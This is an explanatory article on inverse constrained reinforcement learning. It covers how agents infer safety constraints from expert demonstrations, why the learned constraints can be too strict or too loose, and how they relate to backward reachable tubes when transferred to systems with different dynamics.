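# Training Agents Under Constraints Learned from Demonstrations: Exploration, Compounding Errors and Violations

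## What is a learned constraint, and how does an agent train under it?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, cost, and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep cost within a limit. Normally an engineer specifies the cost. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is for cases where nobody can. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as inferring, from demonstrations of experts' behaviour, the implicit constraints they follow. The inferred cost is a learned constraint, and an agent trains under it as though an engineer had specified it.

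*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. An agent starts at the bottom left of a map and earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal at the bottom right. It can cross a lower bridge, which is the shorter route, or an upper one. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. An agent that only maximises reward in the simulator learns to cross the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. Because this route earns less reward, the expert probably has a reason to avoid the shorter one. The learner concludes that the lower bridge is off limits but never discovers why.

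Every demonstrated trajectory (one run from start to finish) is safe, so the learner must infer what is forbidden from what the demonstrations leave out. Anwar and colleagues think this is worth the trouble because a task's goal is often easy to specify but its prohibitions are not. A human driver asked to "minimise travel time" will follow traffic rules and protect passers-by without being told to, but a reinforcement learner will pursue only the objective it is given.

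### The constrained problem

The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states s, actions a, the probabilities with which one state follows another, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) that is zero or positive, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Two totals describe a policy π:

J(π, r) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

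J(π, c) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)

The problem is to maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α, where α is the budget.

If α is zero, the constraint is hard, as with the lion, and the policy may never enter a state-action pair that carries a cost. If α is above zero, the constraint is soft. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint permits even very costly state-action pairs as long as the chance of reaching them is small. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.05 allows the agent to crash in one run out of twenty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other embodied systems, also notes that a budget on expected cost guarantees nothing about any individual trajectory.

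One more definition is useful for comparing the expert with the learner. The occupancy measure ρ records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, discounted over time and scaled so that the whole sums to one:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · sum over t of γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected total cost is then a weighted sum, J(π, c) = Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a policy that puts 2% of its occupancy on state-action pairs of cost 1 has an expected total cost of 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. In the cartoon, the expert's occupancy is zero on the lower bridge. A learner in the middle of training has some occupancy on nearly every pair, so any cost function it uses must assign a cost to all of them, including those the expert never demonstrated.

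### Training with a price on cost

A common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − α)

For a fixed policy, the inner minimisation chooses λ. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers the whole expression without limit. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is reached when the penalty term is zero, which leaves the plain reward. The outer maximisation therefore chooses the highest-reward policy among those within budget.

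No practical algorithm solves the inner problem outright and then the outer one. It takes small steps on both. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, a method for teams of agents with a shared constraint, write out the standard pair of updates. The policy moves in the direction that raises the expression above. The multiplier moves by

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J(π, c) − α))

where η is a step size. The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward, r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, so almost any standard algorithm can do it. When the algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used one, the combination goes by the name PPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier step just compares measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price.

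Some made-up numbers show how the two interact. Suppose the budget is 25, the current policy's expected cost is 40, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × 15 to 0.65. A shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward and adds 2 units of cost had a net value of zero under the old multiplier. Under the new one its net value is −0.3, so the next policy updates push the agent away from it. If expected cost later drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.05 and the penalty for adding cost becomes slightly smaller.

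The multiplier λ is updated in small steps because jumping straight to its exact value would make it switch between extremes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exact value is zero whenever cost is below budget and the largest permitted λ whenever cost is above it, with intermediate values possible only exactly at the boundary. Small steps avoid this switching, but λ can still oscillate because the policy changes while λ is responding to it. Small steps also make λ lag. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy may violate its constraint while the multiplier is still adapting, and physical systems often need separate safeguards both during and after training. These problems arise even when the cost is exactly right. When the cost is itself an estimate, λ also responds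 to the estimate's errors.

### Inferring the cost from demonstrations

ICRL starts from a CMDP with the cost missing. The true constraint, c\*, is the cost the expert respected, and ĉ is the cost the learner infers. The learner has the demonstrations, a simulator and the reward function. It needs the reward because, as Liu and colleagues note, many combinations of reward and constraint could produce the same behaviour. An expert on the upper bridge may fear a lion or may like the view, and fixing the reward in advance rules out the second explanation.

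In the method of Anwar and colleagues, a neural network ζ gives each state-action pair a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means permissible. The learned cost is ĉ = 1 − ζ. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold ĉ fixed and train a policy with the Lagrangian method to maximise reward within the budget.
2. Hold the policy fixed, sample trajectories from it, and adjust ζ so that scores rise on the pairs the expert visited and fall on the pairs the learner visited.

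Where both of them go, the two pushes roughly cancel. Where only the learner goes, the score drops and the cost goes up.

The second update comes from a likelihood argument. It assumes that the expert chooses among permitted trajectories with probability proportional to exp(β · reward), where β sets how strongly the expert favors higher rewards. Forbidding a trajectory redistributes its probability among the others. If the expert never took that trajectory, the demonstrations become more probable, and the gain is largest when the forbidden trajectory had a high reward. As in the bridge example, a route's absence from the demonstrations is therefore strong evidence that it is forbidden if its reward is high, but very weak evidence if it is a pointless detour.

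On its own, this would forbid everything the expert did not do, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that pulls all scores towards 1 and favours the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the data. Even then, several constraints usually fit the same demonstrations equally well.

The lion requires a hard constraint, but the network in the first update never outputs exactly 1, so every trajectory has some positive learned cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore train the soft version of the problem and describe their budget as very small (their table of settings gives it as 0.0). Multiplying the step scores to score a whole trajectory makes this worse. A run of 200 steps that each score 0.99 gets a total of about 0.13. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*,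 object that this is very strict, since one doubtful step can give an entire run a low score. They expect it to make agents overly cautious. They also expect the opposite failure, where a large enough reward leads the agent to take steps that score around 0.5, which the network effectively cannot classify.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the whole alternation on a small grid, where the agent tries to find the shortest path from a start cell to a goal cell.

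- **Round 1.** There is no constraint yet, so the policy goes straight to the goal. The expert's path is different. The algorithm infers that the region on the straight path, which the expert left out, must be infeasible.
- **Round 2.** The policy looks for the best path around that region and finds a new one. The expert did not take this path either, so its unshared region becomes infeasible too.
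- **Round 3 and after.** The same two steps repeat until the learner's path reproduces the expert's, at which point there is nothing left to forbid.

The learned constraint in this example grows only in places where the learner has just been. The simulated agent therefore has to cross the lower bridge, probably many times, before ĉ begins to penalize crossing it. The method gets part of its information from these violations of the true constraint.

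### While the constraint is changing, and after it is frozen

During ICRL, the learned constraint is provisional. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as two nested loops. The inner loop is a full constrained training run, and the outer loop trains a classifier to separate learner from expert. This is slow because the inner loop runs again each time the constraint changes. Anwar and colleagues reduce the number of policy updates by making up to ten constraint updates for each one. They reweight the old trajectories to correct for the change in the constraint ζ, and stop the constraint updates early if the old and new policies drift too far apart.

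After learning ĉ, researchers may freeze it and use it to train a policy for another task or machine. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from demonstrations by Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. For the point robot, they had to relearn the constraint from Ant's position coordinates alone, because the two robots have little else in common. *ILCL* (2025), which infers constraints on the order and timing of events, trains a new policy under the learned constraint in each newly generated environment.

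People want a constraint rather than just a penalty largely because a constraint can be reused on new tasks. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths. The short one earns 10 and the long one 9, and the expert always takes the long one. A penalty of 1.5 on the short path would explain this, since it lowers the short path's value to 8.5, but so would a prohibition. If the long path earns only 8 on a new task, an agent with the penalty switches to the short path, because 8.5 beats 8, while an agent with the prohibition stays on the long one. A Lagrangian learner also uses a penalty, λĉ, but λ can change on the new task, and it keeps rising as long as the short path keeps the agent over budget.

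The learner goes beyond the demonstrations both in the inner loop and under a frozen constraint. In the inner loop, the early constraints forbid very little. Under a frozen constraint, a new body, reward or layout leads the agent to new places, and any reinforcement learner tries many bad actions before it finds good ones. If the inner loop finds a high-reward region that ĉ wrongly permits, those visits go into the next constraint update and the score there falls. Once the constraint is frozen, the same visits change only the policy, so the agent learns to keep returning for the high reward and low learned cost.

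### What a violation count refers to

Papers in this area use "violations" and "cost" for several different quantities, and a method can score well on one and badly on another.

The most important distinction is between learned cost and true cost. The multiplier responds only to the learned cost, J(π, ĉ). *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which learns its cost from preferences rather than demonstrations, uses the learned function in every cost term of the policy's training. A policy can satisfy J(π, ĉ) ≤ α and still cross the lower bridge every time if ĉ scores the bridge as safe. It can also far exceed α under ĉ without violating the true constraint. Researchers can count true violations only because they wrote the true cost, c\*, into the test environment, where it is hidden from the learner.

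The violation rate also depends on the unit of counting. Anwar and colleagues report the average number of violations per time step, whereas *ILCL* counts a whole episode as violated if any step in it breaks the true constraint. If 1% of time steps are violations and episodes last 200 steps, the share of violated episodes could be 100%, with two violations in each, or 1%, with one episode in 100 breaking the constraint at every step.

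An agent can violate a constraint during training even if its finished policy satisfies it. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured violations both during training and by the finished policy for four constrained learners that had access to the true cost. They measured training violations as the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget over the whole run, as a fraction of that budget. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, all four learners were within budget at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. For one of the three, P3O, the average excess was larger than the budget itself. On two navigation tasks, every learner noticeably violated the constraint, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent having to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it. These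 learners had the correct cost from the first step, so there is no obvious reason to expect a learner that uses ĉ instead to do better.

Whether such training violations matter depends on where they happen. Anwar and colleagues train in a simulator that contains no information about the constraint, which they call the nominal environment. A violation there only produces a trajectory for the classifier to learn from. Their separate test environment ends the episode at the first violation. The same exploration would break things on a physical robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) observe in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that ICRL usually assumes a simulator and typically relies on repeated online exploration, a risk they consider unacceptable in safety-critical settings.

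## What can demonstrations say about places the expert never went?

An agent in training visits states far from the expert's trajectories, and ĉ assigns a cost to every state it visits. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues divide the states an expert never visited into those that are forbidden and those that are allowed but offer too little reward to be worth visiting. Both kinds are absent from the demonstrations, so a method needs further information or an additional assumption to tell them apart.

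### Why many constraints fit

Liu and colleagues draw one demonstrated path and three different forbidden regions that all explain it. A barrier across the central row accounts for the expert's detour. Barriers in the top and bottom rows barely affect the expert's choice of route, so the demonstrations provide very little evidence of whether they exist.

The same ambiguity shows up in the algebra. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat ICRL as a game in which one player trains a policy π and the other picks the cost function that best separates π from the expert π_E. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same objective. In terms of occupancy measures, the second player maximises

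J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) = Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) · c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Each state-action pair adds to the score its cost times the learner's occupancy minus the expert's. If neither visits a pair, it adds zero whatever its cost. Two constraints that differ only on such pairs therefore get the same score, and further training on the same trajectories cannot separate them. If only the learner visits a pair, the difference is positive, so raising the pair's cost always improves the score, even if the pair is safe.

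### The maximum-likelihood rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised the likelihood rule that Anwar and colleagues and most later methods build on. For a set C of forbidden pairs, the probability of a permitted trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) adds up exp(β R) over all permitted trajectories. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so C can raise their probability only by shrinking Z(C). The best C therefore removes as much probability as possible from the unconstrained problem without removing any demonstrated trajectory.

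Suppose the map with the lion has just three routes, with rewards of −10 for the lower bridge, −12 for the upper bridge and −20 for a long, harmless detour. The expert takes the upper bridge, and β = 1.

| Forbidden | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.119 |
| Detour only | 0.119 |
| Lower bridge only | 0.9997 |
| Lower bridge and detour | 1 |

Forbidding the lower bridge explains almost all of the demonstrated behaviour, but also forbidding the safe detour gives a slightly higher likelihood. If C can be any set of pairs, maximising likelihood alone therefore always selects the largest constraint that the demonstrations allow.

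Scobee and Sastry keep C small by building it greedily. They considered penalising its size, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. They start with no constraints and consider only minimal ones, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. In each round they add the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when adding a constraint would bring the predicted trajectories closer to the demonstrated ones by less than a chosen threshold, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). After two additions, the search is guaranteed to have removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove, and the guarantee never falls below about 63% as more are added.

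The threshold affects whether missed constraints or false ones are more common. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the search found real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints could match the data closely even though many were false. Both kinds of mistake also occurred on a small scale in a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method located the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked and forbade three cells outside it.

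Researchers still use this approach. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe ICRL as a search for the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and note that an exact search is intractable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) updates its constraints by a greedy search over states that no expert visited, and also estimates how experts' preferences differ.

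### The classifier version

Greedy search needs a list of candidates, which a robot with continuous joint angles does not have. Anwar and colleagues use their network ζ in place of C. With ζ(τ) for the product of a trajectory's step scores, the two pushes in their constraint update are the two terms of the log-likelihood's gradient:

∇L = (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over expert trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over policy trajectories)

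The regulariser, which favours small constraints, is

R = −δ · Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

with δ at 0.5 or 0.6 in their experiments. The sum in R runs over the same expert and policy trajectories as the gradient, so the regulariser has no direct effect anywhere else.

The regulariser also weakens where prohibitions are strongest. Differentiating R gives δ · ζ(τ) · ∇ log ζ(τ) for each trajectory. If both terms average over the same policy trajectories, this gradient is δ · ζ(τ) times as strong as the one that pushes towards "forbidden". For the 200-step run with a total score of 0.13, its strength is 8% of the other's when δ = 0.6.

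### How a classifier comes to forbid too much

Kim and colleagues trace over-conservative constraints to the common practice of rewarding a policy for entropy, meaning randomness in its actions, to keep it exploring. If the policy class is flexible enough, such a policy visits every reachable state with some probability. The occupancy difference is then positive on every reachable state the expert avoided, so the constraint player gains by forbidding all of them. This holds even if the policy's occupancy of a state is only one in a million, unless a regulariser outweighs the gain.

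The derivation by Anwar and colleagues needs the entropy term because their likelihood assumes a maximum-entropy policy. But their table of settings lists the entropy bonus as zero, so the policy they trained was not rewarded for staying random. The argument therefore applies fully to the method as described, but only partly to the version they ran.

Learned constraints are sometimes too conservative in practice. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, a binary classifier and a variant of the imitation method GAIL. When they transferred the learned constraints to other robots, agents trained under either baseline's constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints. They concluded that both baselines had forbidden too many state-action pairs. In a maze with ten tasks, Kim and colleagues found that a network trained on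 one task learned false walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Training on demonstrations of all ten tasks removed most of these walls.

Where the learner and the expert overlap, the conflicting updates do not always cancel out. Liu and colleagues warn that this slows training and can cause safe states to be misclassified. One remedy they describe is to first identify the policy data that is reliably infeasible, then train the classifier only on that data and the demonstrations.

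A method can also forbid everything unfamiliar on purpose. According to Kim and colleagues, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) assumes that any unseen behaviour is unsafe and restricts the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. The safety guarantee holds because expected cost is linear in occupancy. If every demonstrated policy has J(π, c\*) ≤ α, any mixture of them does too. The method does not need to know the reward. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to replaying old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

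### How it comes to permit too much

Neither the gradient nor the regulariser has any data from places no training policy has visited. The network still outputs a score there, which depends on its initial weights and on what it learned elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues use networks with tanh hidden units, which flatten out for large inputs, so the score levels off at a constant far from the data in any fixed direction. The training objective doesn't determine whether that constant is close to 0 or 1.

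A simpler function class can help. Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit and a position limit for a simulated four-legged robot by allowing only linear functions of speed or position. A linear boundary has so few parameters that data near one part of it determines the rest. Extending the boundary this way depends on the assumption that it is linear, so if the real boundary curves away outside the data, the learned one will be wrong there.

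Since the inner loop optimizes for reward, the regions it leaves unsampled are mostly those that yield little reward under the current function or that the policy failed to discover. An agent with the same reward function has little reason to go there after training either, but a new reward function can give it one.

### What it would take to identify the constraint

Kim and colleagues also work out when demonstrations would determine c\* everywhere, up to scale. With |S| states and |A| actions, c\* is a list of |S||A| unknown numbers, and each expert that uses up exactly the whole budget supplies one linear equation in them. Lemma 3.2 therefore asks for |S||A| distinct experts. Each must be optimal for its own task, use up the whole budget, and be able to earn more reward if the constraint were looser. No expert's occupancy may be a mixture of the others', and none may lie on the boundary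 of the set of possible occupancies.

In a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, c\* has 400 entries, so the lemma requires 400 such experts. To stay off the boundary, each expert must sometimes take each of the four actions in every state it can reach. Real datasets fall far short of this. Anwar and colleagues used 45 demonstrations for their Ant robot, but all of them came from one expert with one reward, so they count as a single expert here. Kim and colleagues used ten tasks in their maze.

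An expert cannot meet the condition while obeying a hard constraint like the lion. If it sometimes takes every action, it will sometimes step onto the lower bridge, and with non-negative costs and a budget of zero, one such step is a violation. Kim and colleagues avoid this in their formal setup by allowing costs between −1 and 1, so that negative costs can offset positive ones. Subtracting a suitable constant from the cost of every step puts a soft constraint in that form.

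The count of 400 also changes with an infinite horizon and discounting. Occupancies then obey one conservation equation per state, since an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters. Policies can therefore differ in only 400 − 100 = 300 independent ways, and part of c\* remains undetermined however many experts there are. That part adds the same total cost to every policy, so it matters only if the dynamics change.

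Kim and colleagues do not recommend aiming for these conditions. They call identifiability "too strong a goal" because it requires the value of the constraint everywhere, whereas a learner usually has a reason to visit only some states. They instead prove a weaker result about the policy. With enough rounds of the game, at least one of the learned constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and incurs almost no more true cost. This is because if no cost function in the allowed class assigns the learner a higher cost than the expert, then neither does c\*, provided it belongs to that class.

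This argument works well for a single task and a finished policy. It is weaker for a frozen constraint, which is meant to work with rewards that lead the agent elsewhere, and it does not cover the states a policy passes through while it is still learning. Kim and colleagues also leave out errors caused by having few demonstrations. And a policy can match the expert's safety under a constraint that marks something other than failure, as Qadri and colleagues found with the backward reachable tube.

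### The set of admissible costs

Another response to the ambiguity is to describe every cost function that fits rather than pick one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this the feasible cost set. They compare each action with the expert's behaviour in the same state, looking both at the total reward that would follow and at the total cost:

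- If the expert takes the action, its expected cost equals the expert's average from that state.
- If the expert does not take it although it would earn more, its expected cost must be higher than the expert's.
- If the expert does not take it and it would earn no more, its expected cost must not be higher.

The first two conditions follow from the assumption that the expert is optimal. The third comes from the preference for minimal constraints. Under a hard constraint, the third condition sets the cost of every unrewarding action to zero, even if the action is dangerous. Yue and colleagues found that the learned constraint never fully matched the true one in two of their four gridworlds, which they attribute to true constraints that did not affect the expert's best behaviour. A low learned cost in such places reflects the preference for minimal constraints and is not evidence of safety.

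To apply these conditions, a learner has to know the environment's dynamics P and the expert's policy, and it usually has only estimates of both. Yue and colleagues show that for every cost c in the true set, the estimated set contains some ĉ with

|c − ĉ| ≤ γ |(P − P̂) V| + |A − Â| · z

Here V is the expert's expected future cost, and A is the reward advantage, the extra reward from taking an action once and then following the expert. The weight z converts advantage into cost, and hats mark estimates. The error in A comes partly from the dynamics and partly from the expert's policy. With γ = 0.99, their bound multiplies the dynamics error by 198 and the policy error by about 197, because a small error at each step affects all later steps.

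These errors can move an action from one condition to another. Suppose two bridges are equally long and safe, and the expert uses both, but the few available demonstrations show only one. The estimated policy then gives the other bridge a probability of zero. If the estimated dynamics also make that bridge look slightly faster, it falls under the second condition and gets a cost. Conversely, if the estimated dynamics make a dangerous shortcut look slower than it is, the shortcut falls under the third condition and the learner permits it.

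Yue and colleagues also bound the uncertainty for each pair in terms of N, the number of times the learner has visited it:

error(s, a) ≤ min( σ √(ℓ / 2N), C_max )

C_max is the largest possible cost, ℓ grows slowly with N, and σ depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards. For an unvisited pair the bound is C_max, so any cost from zero to C_max is admissible. The bound also improves very slowly. In the 100-state grid, with γ = 0.9, a maximum reward and maximum cost of 1, a smallest non-zero advantage of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a pair needs about 320 million visits before the bound drops below C_max. This is a worst-case figure, and in the gridworld experiments the learned policies approached the expert's performance far more readily than it suggests.

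*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the distance between the whole true set and the whole estimated set. The state-action pair with the fewest visits determines the bound, so one rarely visited pair is enough to keep it large.

More exploration would reduce these errors, and the 2024 paper includes algorithms for choosing where to explore. But its analysis assumes that the learner observes the expert's action in every state the learner visits. With a fixed set of demonstrations, exploration can improve the estimate of the dynamics but provides no new information about what the expert would do in a state the expert never reached.

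## Does the learned constraint mark failure, or states where failure is unavoidable?

Some of the states that a safe expert never visits are failures, and others make failure unavoidable. A car heading for a tree at 20 metres per second, on a track too narrow for swerving, needs 25 metres to stop if full braking slows it by 8 m/s each second. If it is still at full speed 24 metres from the tree, it has not crashed yet, but it will whatever the driver does. A careful driver's demonstrations contain neither the crash nor those last 24 metres at full speed. Qadri and colleagues found that under ideal conditions the learned constraint ĉ marks both kinds of state. It therefore covers more than the true constraint c\* and depends on the car's brakes as well as on the tree.

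### The failure set and the tube around it

The failure set F contains the states in which the true constraint is already broken. Here that means every state in which the car touches the tree. The backward reachable tube (BRT) contains F and also every state from which the car can no longer avoid F. With d for the distance to the tree, v for speed and b for the strongest possible braking, the car is in the tube whenever

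d < v² / (2b)

At 20 m/s this gives 25 metres for b = 8 and 50 metres for b = 4. Weaker brakes enlarge the tube but don't change the failure set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar example with a pedestrian, and calls a state "irrecoverable" if it is inside the tube but outside the failure set.

The formal definition also allows for disturbances such as wind or a slippery road. A state is safe if some policy keeps the system out of F forever against every possible disturbance, and the tube contains all other states. If oil on the track could cut the braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the tube at 20 m/s extends to 40 metres, even when the track is dry. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives the same definition with a time limit on reaching the failure set.

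Engineers who know F and the dynamics can compute the tube with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin from F that the system will ever have if the controller maximises that margin and the disturbance minimises it. The tube is the set of states where V is negative. For the car on a dry track, V = d − v²/(2b). At 20 metres and 20 m/s, V is −5, because the car needs five more metres to stop than it has. ICRL is given only the demonstrations, not F.

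### Why the demonstrations fit both

Lemma 4.1 of the paper considers two experts with the same objective, one that must never enter F and one that must never enter the tube. It shows that the two problems have the same solutions. The tube contains F, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids F. A policy that never enters F can't enter the tube either, because from there it would end up in F.

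An observer who sees only safe driving therefore cannot tell whether the driver is avoiding the trees or the states from which hitting one is unavoidable. Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood rule does not distinguish the two either. Any trajectory that enters the tube later enters F, unless the recording stops first, so forbidding F already excludes it. Forbidding the rest of the tube as well leaves the likelihood unchanged.

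The lemma assumes the worst disturbance the definition allows. If the track is usually dry, a driver can be 30 metres from the tree at 20 m/s, inside the 40-metre tube, and still stop in time. Demonstrations recorded in good conditions may therefore cross a tube computed for bad ones.

### One exact round of ICRL

Theorem 4.2 goes further and shows which set a learner picks. It covers a single round in which every step is exact.

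1. The learner starts with ĉ = 0, which permits everything, and trains a policy to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. With the bonus, this policy visits every state.
2. The expert maximises the same objective under the true constraint. It visits every state outside the tube and no state inside it.
3. The learner fits the best possible classifier between the two sets of visited states.

Up to an added constant, the best classifier is the log of the ratio between the two occupancies:

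ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

The cost ĉ is infinite exactly on the BRT, because there the expert's occupancy is zero and the learner's is positive. Everywhere else both occupancies are positive, so ĉ is finite.

Suppose the learner spends 1% of its time in some state. Then ĉ is −0.69 if the expert spends 2% of its time there, and 9.2 if the expert spends one millionth of its time there. The theorem relies on distinguishing a finite value such as 9.2 from infinity, which is impossible with a finite dataset. An expert that visits a state once in a million steps will probably never visit it in a few hundred demonstrations, so the state will look the same in the data as one inside the tube.

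Qadri and colleagues assume a perfect solver and call their other assumptions "fairly mild". The coverage assumption is not mild in practice, and they partly concede this when they remark that one expert is unlikely to visit the whole safe region. They therefore sum the occupancies of experts on many tasks. If the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint, the proof still holds with this sum in place of the single expert's occupancy, because none of the experts enters the tube.

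An expert who visits every safe state may still visit some very rarely. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies policies trained with an entropy bonus near a hard constraint. In its gridworld, a safe agent beside a cliff can use only three of its four actions, which caps its entropy there at ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An entropy bonus therefore tends to keep agents away from the edge, and a larger bonus keeps them further away. If experts behave like this, their demonstrations are sparsest just outside the tube, where the classifier has to draw its boundary. Missing visits there would push the boundary outwards and make ĉ over-conservative.

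The proof also assumes that both policies can reach the states it assigns to them. For example, a car already inside a clearing completely ringed by trees could stay there safely, so the clearing is not in the tube. No expert can drive in from outside, but a learner can if the trees in its simulator aren't solid. ĉ then marks the safe clearing as forbidden. A state that neither policy can reach has a ratio of zero over zero, so the theorem doesn't assign it a cost.

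### The Dubins car experiment

Qadri and colleagues used a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle described by its position and heading, to see how close an imperfect solver gets. The car drifts forward at a speed of 0.6, and the controller can turn it and add forward or backward speed. Both controls are limited to ±1.5 in an agile version and ±0.7 in a non-agile one. A disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The true constraint is a circular obstacle of radius 1.

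These limits make a large difference near the obstacle. Suppose the car faces the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it straight ahead at 0.6. In full reverse, the agile car backs away at 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3. The non-agile car still moves towards the obstacle at 0.5 and has to turn away in time, so its tube is larger.

The researchers trained experts with access to the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations for each version of the car, with varied starts and goals. They ran the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues for five rounds on the demonstrations alone. The inner loop used a large fixed penalty for violating ĉ instead of a Lagrange multiplier. They limited the constraint network's output to between −1 and 1 and counted states scoring above 0.6 as unsafe. For comparison, they computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 cells.

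The learned constraints looked like the computed tubes, and the non-agile car's constraint was the larger of the two, as the theory predicts. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to sparse expert data in parts of the state space. They capped the number of tasks at about 200 because each task needs a full reinforcement learning run inside the loop.

The numerical evidence is less clear than the pictures. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) over three training runs, but according to the chart's caption, these scores compare the learned set with the true *failure set*. If the caption is right, the scores do not measure agreement with the tube, and the support for the tube in this experiment comes mainly from the pictures. The experiment also covers only one low-dimensional system, which is limited evidence for a claim about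 ICRL in general.

The experiment suggests why earlier researchers could miss the distinction. According to Qadri and colleagues, ICRL papers commonly use agile systems, which can stop or turn away almost at once. The tube for such a system barely extends beyond the failure set, so a constraint that marks the tube appears to mark just the obstacle.

### Moving the constraint to a system with different dynamics

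The tube depends on the dynamics, so a constraint that approximates it does too. Qadri and colleagues consider a constraint learned on one system and used to train a policy for another with the same state variables but different control limits. They assume three systems with nested tubes. The agile system can always escape, so its tube equals F. The moderately agile system has a larger tube, and the non-agile system has the largest. For example, at 20 m/s, cars that stop instantly, brake at 8 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s² have tubes that extend 0, 25 and 50 metres beyond F.

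When a constraint is learned from an agile car and transferred to a less agile one, it covers only the tree. By Lemma 4.1, the best policy that avoids the tree also avoids the new car's own tube, so the weakly braked car brakes 50 metres from the tree without being instructed to. The finished policy is not over-conservative.

When a constraint learned from a less agile car is transferred to a more agile one, it requires 50 metres of stopping distance for a car that needs 25. The transferred constraint is over-conservative, so the policy loses reward by avoiding states from which the car could easily have stopped. The transfer can also leave no feasible policy. If a task starts the more agile car 40 metres from the tree at 20 m/s, the car could stop in time, but it already violates the constraint at the first step. Qadri and colleagues assume that a feasible policy exists and list the case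 where none does as another limit on transfer. In that case, a Lagrangian learner would keep raising λ because no policy could satisfy the constraint.

**Moderately agile to non-agile.** If the tubes are exact and nested, this transfer adds no restriction to the finished policy. The paper calls it over-conservative too, but that doesn't follow from its own assumptions. It argues that the non-agile car must avoid every state from which it would enter the borrowed 25-metre tube, and that this set contains the car's own 50-metre tube. The two sets are in fact equal, because the car must stay out of its own tube to avoid the tree at all, and that already keeps it out of the 25-metre one. The same reasoning works for any forbidden set that contains F and fits inside the new system's tube.

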